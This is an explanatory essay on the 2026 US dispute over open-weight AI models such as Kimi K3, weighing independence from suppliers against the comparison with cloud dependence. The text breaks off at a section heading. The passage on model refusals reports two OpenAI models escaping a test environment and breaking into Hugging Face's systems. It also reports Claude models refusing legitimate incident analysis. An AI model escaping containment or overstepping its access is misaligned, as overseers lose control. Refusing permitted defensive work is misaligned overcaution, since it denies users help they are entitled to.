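# Open-weight AI regulation and the comparison with dependence on cloud computing

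## What open-weight models are and how the 2026 dispute over them began

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. The best-known American models are closed, meaning that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights private and sell access to the models. In July 2026, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, set off a dispute over whether the US government should limit such models. Defenders of open release argue that limits would leave businesses and governments dependent on the few companies that sell access to closed models. One reply is that businesses already depend on a few cloud providers (companies that rent out computing and storage, such as Amazon Web Services), so this dependence is ordinary and gives no special reason to accept the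 risks of open release.

### Weights and what a developer can publish

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. The program converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment. During training, which is slow and expensive, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output is good. The weights then stay fixed, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

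Kimi K3, made by the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about four and a half bits per weight, so Moonshot must be storing most of the weights at low precision to save memory. Even then, the full model is too big for one ordinary AI chip and has to run on a group of them.

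Developers choose how much of a model to release. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's machines or those of hosts it has chosen, and customers use the model as a service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights but usually withholds the training data and the full training code. Outsiders can then run and alter the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on. A fully open-source release includes the data and the code as well. News coverage often blurs the distinction between open-weight and open-source models. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights with a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, which is more than the weights alone but less than a fully open-source release.

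Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence can limit how it is used. Moonshot's licence for K2, the predecessor to K3, required any product built on the model to display the name "Kimi K2" if the product had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. That condition is light, but a stricter licence could bar some commercial uses altogether.

Both sides of the July 2026 dispute agree that developers cannot take back model weights once they have published them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, cites this as a reason for caution. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can patch the model or switch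 it off, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people move to it.

### Three ways to use a model

How a business gets access to a language model determines who has power over the business. It can send requests to the developer through an API, the interface that connects a customer's software to a model on someone else's machines. If the weights are public, it can instead buy a similar service from another company that has downloaded them, or run the model itself on machines it owns or rents, which is called self-hosting.

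| Who can... | Developer's API | Open-weight model at another host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| change the price? | The developer | The host, with rival hosts free to undercut it | Nobody, for the model; suppliers of machines and power, for the rest |
| change the model? | The developer, which can also retire old versions | The host, for its own copy only | The user |
| see the data? | The developer, within its contract and the law | The host, but not the developer | The user, and possibly the cloud provider if the machines are rented |
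| refuse a request? | The developer, through training, filters and account rules | The host, through filters and account rules; refusals from training remain | Only refusals from training remain, and the user can try to train them away |
| end the service? | The developer | The host | The user, or the cloud provider if the machines are rented |

A company that hosts an open-weight model has almost the same powers over its customers as a developer has over API customers, but it cannot stop others from offering the same file. How well its customers are protected therefore depends on how many rival hosts there are and how easily customers can move between them. A company that runs the model itself is protected because it has its own copy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models following Kimi*, American companies have adopted the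 Chinese models because they can keep their data in-house and because running costs fall sharply.

A model's refusals have two sources. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and that training is reflected in the weights people download. Developers also put filters and account rules around the model, which the download doesn't include. This difference mattered in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. According to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the break-in with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. The staff then used Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese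 company Z.ai. If GLM-5.2 had been closed, Nvidia and Hugging Face would have needed Z.ai's agreement to alter and use it this way.

The power to end a service matters most for the argument about dependence, and the suspension of Claude models in June 2026 made many customers aware of it. Governments can use this power too. An order to a developer or host takes effect for every customer at once, whereas enforcing an order against self-hosting requires finding each copy.

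K3 went through two of these arrangements in its first fortnight. Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Until then, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), outside developers could not inspect, modify or run it. For those eleven days, K3's customers were in the same position as customers of a closed model.

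### The events of July 2026

The dispute had been building for months. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models through proxy accounts, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That month, the State Department also sent embassies a cable that named Moonshot and told them to draw attention to theft by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). By June, a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to do business with firms on that list. The administration held off to avoid friction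 with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and said that it outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its price was far below theirs. K3 was closer to the frontier, the highest level of capability at the time, on some tasks than on others. A week later, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly reported that K3 was significantly less capable than other frontier models at cyberattacks and related work.

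On 20 July, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that officials were again considering ways to shut Chinese open models out of the American market. Much of what people later repeated about a coming ban comes from this story, but the specific measures it describes date from 2025. That year, officials considered Entity List designations for several Chinese labs, an official advisory to discourage companies from using their models, and an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked all four proposals. The effort gained momentum by July 2026 because some of those colleagues had left and K3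 had strengthened the position of the national security officials. One source expected no outright ban, only slow pressure through procurement rules and the threat of Entity List designation.

Two days later the administration publicly accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, in a post by Kratsios on X. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a strong "teacher" model a great many questions and trains a "student" model to reproduce its answers, which costs far less than reaching the same ability from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Kratsios objected to Moonshot doing so without permission and at scale. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes his post as saying that Moonshot had "developed a sophisticated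 internal platform" that let it avoid detection by switching quickly between ways of accessing American models.

China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary that Georgetown University's CSET published with *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said on the day of Kratsios's post that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Kratsios was referring to information held by the government, which is hard for outsiders to assess. But even if he is right in every detail, the charge concerns how Moonshot trained K3 rather than the release of its weights, since Moonshot could have distilled Fable and kept the resulting model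 closed.

The administration made the same distinction between legitimate distillation and theft. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that, in the week of the accusation, Kratsios defended open models and called legitimate distillation vital to them, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft.

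The industry letter followed on 24 July with 25 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, and had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison credits Microsoft with organising it, but its public face was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone who runs open models. The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control, and they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, did not sign until the following weekend. Anthropic was then the only frontier developer that had not signed, as Axios noted in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

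Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule on Monday 27 July. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement saying the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The public record of that month contains no proposal from the government, the signatories or Anthropic to ban open-weight models as a category. Bessent's threat concerned Chinese firms that steal. Reports of private discussions describe more drastic options. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account in which senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the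 Chinese developers. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is compatible with Amodei's denial, since a government can restrict Chinese companies without banning open weights. But it helps explain why David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to remove their competition.

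If officials had adopted the harsher options, companies that host Chinese models for others would have suffered most. A liability rule or a ban on dealings would have given a large American cloud provider strong reasons to drop K3. Either would have been much harder to enforce against a firm that had already copied the weights to its own machines, and after 27 July nobody could recall the copies.

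### What the US government has done since

According to the Times, the administration backed off after protests from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. The two federal measures that have since come closest to addressing the dispute do not limit who may publish, download or run model weights.

In early August the administration completed a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review before release. President Trump had ordered it in June, and the White House chose not to publish it. Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), reported that the framework covers closed models and explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. That exemption may not last, because officials told AI executives on 4 August that they were considering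 extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A voluntary scheme would do little about Moonshot's K3, since the company has no reason to seek the US government's favour. Chinese models were still under discussion in separate talks about access and government purchasing.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales of advanced American AI chips to outside data centres in the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The stated aim, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American hardware. This is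 close to the first of Amodei's three requests. If the rule works, Chinese developers may have weaker models to release in future, but it does not affect the models they have already released.

The government has therefore left the main issue undecided. It has two parts, which people in the dispute often conflate. The first is how far, if at all, governments should restrict the open release of model weights. The second is whether the dependence of businesses and governments on closed models is a reason against such restrictions, or is the same as the dependence on cloud providers that they already accept.

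## The case that open release protects access and independence

People who oppose limits on open weights because they worry about dependence on suppliers usually claim that open weights make AI cheaper, give customers control over their data and the model's behaviour, protect customers if a supplier withdraws, and keep the market competitive. These four claims are worth separating because one can be false while another is true. For example, a company might save no money by running Kimi K3 but still benefit from having its own copy if its usual supplier cuts it off.

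### The two letters of July 2026

On 22 July nearly 200 American startups and other organisations, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios through a new body called the Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. According to *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, they argued that American leadership requires both strong domestic open models and the freedom to use open models already circulating worldwide. They also argued that a ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading in other markets, but would weaken the American companies that build on them. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure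 company Particle, said that hundreds of companies would be finished at once because they would have to move to expensive closed suppliers such as Anthropic. "Hundreds" is one founder's guess, but a startup that has set its prices around a cheap model could well lose its whole margin if it had to buy a more expensive one.

The industry letter of 24 July, which Y Combinator also signed, is broader and never mentions China. It opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose freely shared code now supports most of the internet, and its signatories want AI to develop in the same way. The comparison is loose, because nobody can submit a small fix to a file of weights the way programmers do with shared code, as Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs an AI insurance business, points out in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026). Improving a base model takes another training run,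 which few organisations can afford. He concludes that open weights let more people run models, but not necessarily develop them.

The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that governments should still not prohibit open weights. They say attackers use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability, a claim Amodei disputes. They add that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders cannot detect.

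Once a developer publishes a model, it cannot recall the copies held by anyone, whether a criminal or a hospital. Any technical means of switching off dangerous copies would also give someone the power to switch off the hospital's copy. Users are protected from dependence on the developer only because release is irreversible, which also creates the risk of misuse, so a defender of open release has to argue that the protection is worth the risk.

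The signatories oppose "premature" restrictions, which leaves open the possibility of later ones, but they do not explain when a restriction would no longer be premature. They ask policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers and for investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation as a common technique and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with unlawful copying. They published the statement two days after Kratsios accused Moonshot.

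### Lower cost

A closed developer has to recover the cost of training through its prices. A company that downloads K3 pays nothing towards its training, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. The signatories add that customers can reserve frontier models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else. According to Fortune (2026), the delivery company DoorDash, one of the signatories, plans to do roughly this, keeping its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and sending routine analytics to much cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Ramakrishnan notes that Uber, another signatory, capped employees' AI spending at $1,500 a month in June after using up its budget in four months.

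List prices alone don't show how much open weights save. K3 costs $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Ben Thompson warns in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that K3 reportedly uses significantly more tokens to reach the same answer. If it needs more than twice as many output tokens as Sol, its output costs more. Thompson also doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run. He thinks they look cheap only because OpenAI and Anthropic are short of computing capacity and can charge far more than their costs.

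The gap is larger in usage data. Ramakrishnan cites a Linux Foundation analysis of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in which closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much per unit of use as open models. Some of the difference is probably because customers send harder work to more expensive models. The case for savings is strongest for routine, high-volume tasks, where a weaker model is good enough.

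The claim about cost also has the least to do with independence. A customer that uses K3 through a cheap host is still renting access to the model, and a closed developer could match the saving by cutting its prices.

### Control over data and behaviour

A company that runs an open model itself keeps its data in-house and decides when the model changes. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that such a company can also audit how its data is handled, inspect how a fixed version behaves, and run the model offline. The developer of a closed model may offer some of this by contract but can later change the terms.

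James Landay, a director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls a closed frontier model behind an API "the ultimate walled garden" in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). He worries that the longer a customer stays, the more of its history and context the platform accumulates, and the harder it becomes to leave. This lock-in lets a supplier worsen its terms without losing the customer.

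*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes one way developers become locked in to a supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' raw reasoning. Along with the answer, customers get sometimes a summary and an unreadable block of data that lets the same company's model pick up where it left off. A customer that changes supplier can carry over the conclusions but has to rebuild the reasoning behind them. This seems more of a nuisance in the middle of a long task than a lasting barrier to switching. The larger problem is probably the one Ramakrishnan describes, in which a company designs its product around one model's behavior, use of tools and typical mistakes, and discovers how much the product depends on them only when it tries to switch.

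Open weights reduce lock-in to the developer because the customer can move the same model to another host. They do not let the customer find out why the model behaves as it does. Landay shares the instinct behind the industry letter but says that a download without the training data is only "open distribution". He wants universities to build leading models whose data and code anyone can check, and warns that releasing weights alone could replace one set of closed labs with another.

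### Protection when a supplier withdraws

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their public release. Anthropic had no way to cut off foreign nationals alone, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and service returned the next day. Businesses that had built on the models lost access without warning for more than two weeks.

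A company with its own copy of a model does not need anyone's continuing permission to run it. This is the simplest of the four mechanisms, but the industry letter barely covers it. The signatories only mention "single points of failure" in a passage about safety. Hrant Kostanyan makes the argument explicitly in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), comparing closed models to renting and open models to owning. He argues that an outage, a price change or a regulator's order at one of a few closed labs would affect every business that relies on that lab. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the letter.

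The same reasoning applies to countries. If a country's ministries and hospitals use an American API, they depend on the American government as well as on the supplier. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had effectively used what some people had called a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, described the order in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) recounts that politicians who agree on little else, from Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France to Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for AI sovereignty. According to Fortune, some American senators wrote that sudden restrictions create "an opening for the PRC", and Senator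 Kirsten Gillibrand warned that customers abroad would hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign systems.

This is the strongest of the four claims, because open weights protect a customer from government orders that would force a closed supplier to cut off service. Even if Anthropic promised a French bank in writing ten years of uninterrupted service, a government order would override the promise. If the bank ran Moonshot's K3 on its own machines, an order to Moonshot could not remove it.

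However, this protection covers only the model a country already has, not the next one. *Jensen Just Made the Ammunition Free*, a column from the analyst firm theCUBE Research, says, "You own the model. You do not own the roadmap." If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, everyone abroad would keep K3, but it would become outdated, which is why Kostanyan wants countries to develop their own open models. Running a model also takes chips and skilled staff, which a country may have to find abroad.

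Holding the weights does little to protect a customer from its own government. The American startups feared a ban by the US government, which can fine a company for using K3 even though it cannot delete the file. The letters were the only protection available to them. A French bank has less to fear from an American ban, as long as it holds its own copy and runs it on machines outside American control.

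### Competition and the right to exit

The signatories of the industry letter argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. On this view, open weights help even customers who never download them. The Open Source Initiative says that without open models, startups would have to use a handful of closed APIs, at prices set by the same companies that are asking for restrictions.

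Ramakrishnan explains the benefit of open models with the idea of a "credible right to exit". Suppose a company pays $60,000 a month for a closed model, and a host offers an open model that would do the same work for $40,000. The closed model's better output is worth $20,000 a month to the company, and moving would cost $120,000, or $10,000 a month spread over a year. The company would therefore save money by leaving only if the closed supplier charged more than $70,000 a month. A supplier that understands this has a reason to keep its price below that level, so the company benefits without moving. If a government then banned the open model, and the next-best option were an equally good closed rival at $80,000, the supplier could charge up to $90,000 before leaving saved the company money, assuming the same moving cost.

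Philipp Dubach also notes in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) that open weights limit API prices even if most users never run a model themselves. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, says that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". According to Ramakrishnan, the right to exit also discourages suppliers from retiring products abruptly or tightening acceptable-use rules.

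The right weakens if closed models pull further ahead, which raises the $20,000, or if lock-in deepens, which raises the $10,000. Ramakrishnan argues that a company's threat to leave is credible only if it knows how many weeks of engineering the move would take and how much performance it would lose. Many companies have probably never worked this out. A supplier that negotiates each contract separately may also give better terms to customers who could leave than to those who could not.

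Closed suppliers also compete with one another, so open weights add most to competition when those suppliers are few or raise their prices together. The threat of losing customers could not have prevented the June suspension, because Anthropic did not choose to suspend its models. In a case like that, customers have to switch, and they need a working alternative ready beforehand.

### The signatories' interests

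Many of the companies that signed the industry letter would make money from free models. Forlini writes that everyone weighing in on a ban "has a vested business interest in preventing it". Nvidia would sell more chips, and it has particular reason to want new buyers because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on it. Hosting companies can sell access to a model they did not pay to train. Replit builds its product on other companies' models and gains when those get cheaper. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) likewise found that how a company makes money helps predict its position.

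Economists would call models and chips complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Ramakrishnan shows that technology companies have long taken advantage of this. Google, for example, gave away the core of its Android phone software and earned its money from the search and app store that came with it. He concludes that open source makes one layer cheap and moves the profit to a neighbouring one, without ending concentration. The column from theCUBE Research takes a more suspicious view, treating the paragraph on distillation as the letter's real request because distillation lets challengers catch up without spending a billion dollars on training.

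The usual reply is that a claim can be true even if the person making it profits. The same column, whose author sells help with running open models, accepts every main claim in the letter. Closed labs also have money at stake, since cheap open models could reduce their margins as they prepare to go public. The signatories are also more varied than the objection suggests. They include nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation, as well as Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. Other signatories, such as DoorDash, Uber and Siemens, are largely buyers of AI, so their stake is the customer's interest that the letter claims to defend.

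These replies do not fully answer the objection. Nvidia and its customers both gain from cheap models, but they have opposing interests in the price of chips. Cloud providers and their customers have the same conflict over the price of hosting. The signatories are therefore more believable when they say that open weights reduce dependence on model developers than when they suggest that open weights make customers independent in general.

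### Whether open weights undermine investment

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, objects on different grounds. In a post on X of 17 July, which the blogger onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He argues that companies spend heavily on data centres because they expect to sell access to their models. If anyone can download a model nearly as good, the companies can charge less, and investors have less reason to pay for the next one. Ball thinks the state will end up funding training instead. AI would become public infrastructure, as China proposes, a future he calls "a dystopian hellscape". He adds that when he worked in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

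In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, agrees that strong open models cut the closed labs' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, and that this will delay the most powerful systems. He thinks the delay is good for society because it gives people more time to solve hard problems while cheaper models spread through the economy and power is less concentrated. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies. Il Foglio's *The Chinese AI model and the real questions to ask* (2026) makes the related point that openness may slow the concentration of capital in a few labs while speeding up the spread of knowledge.

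Thompson disputes the economics. Even a free model costs money to run, and he believes that OpenAI and Anthropic probably have some of the lowest running costs for work of frontier quality. He imagines three suppliers of an identical product whose costs are $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If buyers need some of the third supplier's output, the price settles at about $20, and the cheapest supplier makes $10 on every unit. A closed lab in that position could do well even with free models on the market. Ball's post lends this some support, since he was unsure that K3 was cheap to run. But the $10 also has to pay for training, an expense that a company hosting somebody else's model doesn't have. Thompson forecasts that sales will grow faster than training costs, so that volume makes up the difference, though Ball could reasonably doubt this.

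A third reply, in continuouswritting's *Open-source communism*, compares models to programming languages, which large companies develop and give away because they profit from the products around them. But Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that the hardware and energy needed for training make a model far more expensive than a traditional open-source project, and asks where the money will come from. The evidence so far suggests that investment has not collapsed. Stanford HAI noted in November 2026, four months after K3, that AI investment had passed $1 trillion, though it might have been higher without open models.

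Ball's prediction about the state is partly right. The signatories of the industry letter ask for public help with computing power and datasets, and Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), calls for public investment in a research commons. But Konwinski also wants money from philanthropists and companies, and a subsidy for training does not make the government the provider of AI, because private hosts could still compete to run the models.

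Some companies also have commercial reasons to fund open models. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June with its weights, training data and training recipe, and it can recover the cost by selling chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that Moonshot can spread K3 far beyond its own limited computing capacity by letting others run it. This self-interest makes the signatories suspect, but it is also one of the better answers to Ball because it gives private companies a reason to keep funding open models. Customers still depend on those companies continuing to find open models worth funding.

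## The reply that businesses already depend on cloud providers

Defenders of open release treat dependence on a supplier as a harm worth taking some risk to avoid. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be the user's property, and suggests that they could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". The reply is that most businesses gave up this kind of independence years ago, when they moved their computing to the cloud. In steps, it runs:

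1. Businesses and governments accept deep dependence on a few cloud providers.
2. Dependence on a few developers of closed models is the same kind of thing.
3. So dependence on closed models gives no special reason to tolerate the risks of open release.

The conclusion is narrow, so someone can accept it without wanting to restrict open weights, and can still like them because they are cheap or useful for research. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that businesses accept dependence on the cloud because it does them little harm, not because they cannot leave. The second premise needs to be tested separately, since a model developer can change how its product behaves as well as whether it runs.

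No one in the 2026 dispute seems to have published this argument in full, so the version above is a reconstruction from shorter remarks, two of them by Amodei. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called open source a "red herring" (also reported in Fortune, 2025) and said of open models that "ultimately you have to host it on the cloud". In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that high entry costs leave some industries, such as the cloud, with only a few companies, and added, "I think that's the same for AI, three, maybe four." Both times he was discussing competition, not regulation. He did not use the comparison in Anthropic's statement of July 2026, where he agreed that open weights give customers greater control.

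A cruder version of this argument circulated on social media after the industry letter. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi quotes a pseudonymous commentator who was amazed to see people applaud Microsoft and Nvidia for "warning about the dangers of vendor lock-in". The signatories of Microsoft's letter do say that customers want to avoid being "locked into a single provider", and they include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies. But this charge of hypocrisy assumes that lock-in is bad, so it does not show that lock-in is harmless.

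These remarks suggest three versions of the reply: dependence on a few suppliers is normal and tolerable, contracts and competition keep it under control, and large open-weight models run on rented cloud machines anyway. The first and third are in slight tension, because someone can call dependence tolerable and still grant that open weights would reduce it, while the third version implies that they wouldn't reduce it by much.

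### Dependence as a normal cost of business

Amazon launched the modern form of cloud computing in 2006, and Google and Microsoft followed within four years. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, puts the industry's worldwide revenue at $632 billion in 2023 and notes that nearly all Fortune 500 companies and a growing number of government agencies, including the Defense Department, use the cloud. In 2019 a journalist tried to stop using anything that ran on Amazon's machines and found it impossible.

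Three companies supply most cloud computing. By mid-2026 Amazon had about 28% of the market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Javaid Sofi in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Oracle was next with 4%. Ramzanali's older figures for the top three were 31%, 24% and 11%, so their combined share had fallen only from 66% to 63%. By Ramzanali's count, the three largest American passenger airlines also have 63% of their market, which somewhat supports the idea that this much concentration is ordinary.

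Businesses have good reasons to rely on cloud providers. A company that rents machines can add more for a busy week and give them up afterwards, and it needs no data centre of its own. Ramzanali, who wants much tighter regulation, grants that the cloud usually costs less than running one's own servers and may be generally more secure.

A drawback of the arrangement became visible on 20 October 2025, when Amazon Web Services failed in northern Virginia, its oldest group of data centres. Amazon attributed the failure to a timing fault between automated programs that maintain the system's internal address records. The fault emptied the record for DynamoDB, a widely used database service, so software could no longer find it. Other Amazon services that relied on DynamoDB then failed too. Full recovery took around 15 hours. Snapchat, Roblox, the payment app Venmo and Lloyds Bank were among the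 many services that stopped working or became unreliable. Most of their users had probably never thought that they depended on Amazon.

Customers did not leave en masse, and Amazon still had the largest share of the market the following year. They may have found occasional disruptions acceptable, or leaving may have been too expensive. Market share alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

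Even customers who are content with their cloud provider weigh only their own losses. Suppose renting saves a company $1 million a year, and a day-long failure every two years costs it $600,000. Failures then cost an average of $300,000 a year, so the company comes out $700,000 ahead. But if a hospital, its drug supplier and its bank all rent from the same provider, they can fail on the same day, when none of them can cover for the others. No customer counts that extra damage when deciding whether to rent. For this reason, Ramzanali recounts, the panel of American regulators that watches for financial crises called banks' use of the big clouds "a potential risk to financial stability".

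Cloud computing shows that sensible businesses will depend on a few suppliers when the terms are good enough. This is evidence against the view that dependence is unacceptable in itself. It is weaker evidence about whether a government should worry when thousands of organisations depend on the same few models, because cloud customers never had to decide that question.

### Contracts and competition as controls

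A more careful defender of the comparison would say that businesses tolerate the cloud because they can manage their dependence on it. Contracts usually guarantee a minimum level of service. A promise of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Customers also keep copies of their data and software in a second location so they can restart there if the first fails. Some split their work among several providers, which gives them a fallback and lets them move tasks to whichever is better or cheaper. Sofi advises companies to keep a second cloud in use where practical and to limit their use of services that only one provider offers.

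Each of these protections is weaker than it sounds. Providers usually compensate customers for a failure with bill credits, which do little for a shop that has lost a day's sales. A second location can share a weakness with the first. In October 2025, some customers outside Virginia also had trouble because a few of Amazon's worldwide functions depended on the Virginia data centres. Using several providers avoids that problem but requires a company to build and maintain its systems for more than one cloud. Ramzanali reports that many customers do this to some extent, but none of them can move work between clouds without difficulty.

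Leaving altogether is harder still. A company that has built its software around one provider's tools has to rewrite parts of that software, retrain its staff and rebuild its connections to outside products. Large datasets take a long time to transfer. Providers have also charged "egress fees" for taking data out, though they charge no separate fee for bringing it in. Some have announced that they are phasing out these fees, but Ramzanali doubts that this will change much, partly because Microsoft has charged more for Office licences when customers move data out of Azure, its cloud service. Sofi notes that Britain's competition regulator concluded after a two-year investigation that technical barriers, egress fees and software licensing lock customers into their existing providers.

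Discounts add to the problem. Cloud providers cut prices for customers that commit to spending a certain amount, and they give free credits to startups that are still choosing what to build on. Both save customers money at first, but they make it hard to compare rivals' real prices. A company that has committed to spending $10 million with one provider also has little reason to send work to another until it has spent that amount.

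Amodei told Patel that in industries like the cloud margins are "not astronomical, but they're not zero". According to Ramzanali, British regulators found that the largest cloud providers earn substantially more than one would expect in a competitive market. Both statements can be true, since profits can be higher than real competition would allow without being astronomical. But the finding makes the cloud a poor example of how competition among three or four companies can protect customers by itself.

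Suppliers of closed models already offer some of the same contractual protections. Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that OpenAI and its competitors give service guarantees and legally binding commitments on confidentiality, and that customers will pay more for a contract with a company worth around a trillion dollars than for similar service from a cheap host. A hospital might reasonably feel safer with such a contract than with an obscure company running K3. This version of the reply is persuasive when the concern is everyday failures and ordinary breaches of confidence.

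The reply is much weaker on price, because it relies on competition, and the right to exit that Ramakrishnan describes is part of that competition. Alderson compares the effect of open models to that of generic drugs on the prices of branded ones. Anyone who says competition will keep model suppliers in check therefore has to explain how well it would do so after a government restricted one of the main competitors. Rivalry among closed labs might be enough, but the cloud market gives little reason to count on it.

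A company that is unhappy with every cloud provider can also buy its own servers. Ramzanali notes that investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have discussed "repatriation", or bringing computing back in-house, because cloud bills reduce the value of software companies. Few large customers will do this completely, but the possibility limits what providers can charge. If nobody published the weights of capable models, a company that was unhappy with every closed model would have to train its own, which almost no company can afford.

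### Open models on rented machines

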